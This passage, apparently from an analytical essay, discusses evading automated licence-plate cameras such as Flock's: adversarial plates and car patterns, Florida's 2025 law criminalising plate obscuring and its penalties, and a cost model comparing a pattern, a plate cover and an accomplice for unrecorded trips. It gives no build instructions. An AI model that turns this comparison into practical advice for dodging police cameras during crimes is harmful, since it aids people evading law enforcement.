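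Camera evasion is harder to classify as crime or research, because a privacy advocate, a toll evader and a burglar may all want a car that the software can't identify. *Fighting Flock* (Schappert, 2026) describes people trying methods that range from physical barriers to AI-generated patterns as opposition to Flock's cameras grows. The patterned Toyota tested that summer was a public demonstration by a security researcher.

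Gilmer and colleagues doubted that an adversarial license plate would help drivers avoid traffic fines. A driver has a reason to keep the plate looking normal, in case the police stop the car. But a sensor in the road triggers the camera, and a person can review the picture, so a plate that fools only the software leads to human review. A spray or cover could defeat both the software and the reviewer.

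This argument is weaker for camera networks that search for wanted vehicles, because a missed plate produces no match for an officer to check. An attacker could benefit there from a plate that people can read but cameras can't. This is one of the few plausible cases in which a subtle change would help an attacker.

On 1 October 2025, Florida tightened its law against obscuring license plates. Police agencies said the aim was to stop tinted covers and devices that hide plates from officers and cameras, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *New Florida license plate law*. *Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025), by the campaign group Ban the Cams, describes the law as an expansion of surveillance.

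The penalties depend on what a person does:

| Conduct | Offence |
|---|---|
| Knowingly obscuring a plate | Second-degree misdemeanor |
| Buying or possessing a plate-obscuring device | Second-degree misdemeanor |
| Making or selling one | First-degree misdemeanor |
| Using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest for it | Third-degree felony |

The Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025) sets out the rules on devices. A second-degree misdemeanor carries a fine of up to $500 and up to 60 days in jail, according to WOGX's *New Florida license plate law*. Obscuring a plate was previously a noncriminal traffic infraction.

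A cover that hides a plate from cameras also hides it from a witness to a hit-and-run. But the law also bans putting material "onto or around" a plate if it interferes with the ability to record any of the plate's features, so a driver could break the law with a plate that every officer can read. The wording also seemed to ban ordinary decorative frames, until officials explained that a frame is acceptable if the number and registration decal remain visible.

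The researchers who designed the adversarial rim argued that it was legal in Texas because it covered no part of the plate. That argument would probably fail in Florida if the rim worked. Florida's law is less clear about a patterned wrap on the car's body, which might hide the vehicle from the software without affecting the plate. The law does not list wanting privacy as a defence, although it makes using a device for a criminal purpose a felony.

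### When would an optimized pattern be worth it?

Consider a driver who wants to make a trip without a camera recording it. The driver could put an optimized pattern around the plate, cover the plate, or pay an accomplice to make the trip in another car. The average cost of each unrecorded trip is

(C/n + c + d · L) / s,

where C is the initial cost, n the number of trips, c the cost per trip, d the chance of being caught on a trip, L the loss if caught and s the chance that the trip goes unrecorded. The following values are invented, except that the pattern's initial cost includes $100 for materials, roughly what the rim cost, and 40 hours of work at $25 an hour.

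| | Optimized pattern | Covered plate | Accomplice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | $1,100 | $30 | $0 |
| Cost per trip | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| Chance of being caught | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of no record | 50% | 95% | 100% |

The cheapest choice depends on how often the driver travels and how much is at stake:

| Situation | Optimized pattern | Covered plate | Accomplice |
|---|---|---|---|
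| One trip, $1,000 loss if caught | $2,202 | $42 | $101 |
| One trip, $50,000 loss if caught | $2,300 | $558 | $150 |
| 1,000 trips, $1,000 loss if caught | $4 | $11 | $101 |

The cover is cheapest for a single trip with little at stake, and the accomplice is cheapest for a serious crime. The pattern becomes cheaper than the cover only after about 250 trips, and cameras would still record half of those trips. That might be enough for a commuter who wants to leave fewer records, but not for a burglar who needs to avoid every camera on the route.

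The pattern has an advantage over a cover only because the attacker is less likely to be caught. If officers noticed it as often as a cover, it would cost $22 per unrecorded trip even over 1,000 trips, twice as much as the cover. A rational attacker would therefore choose an optimized pattern only if it looked ordinary to people, and a bold print over a whole car doesn't look ordinary.
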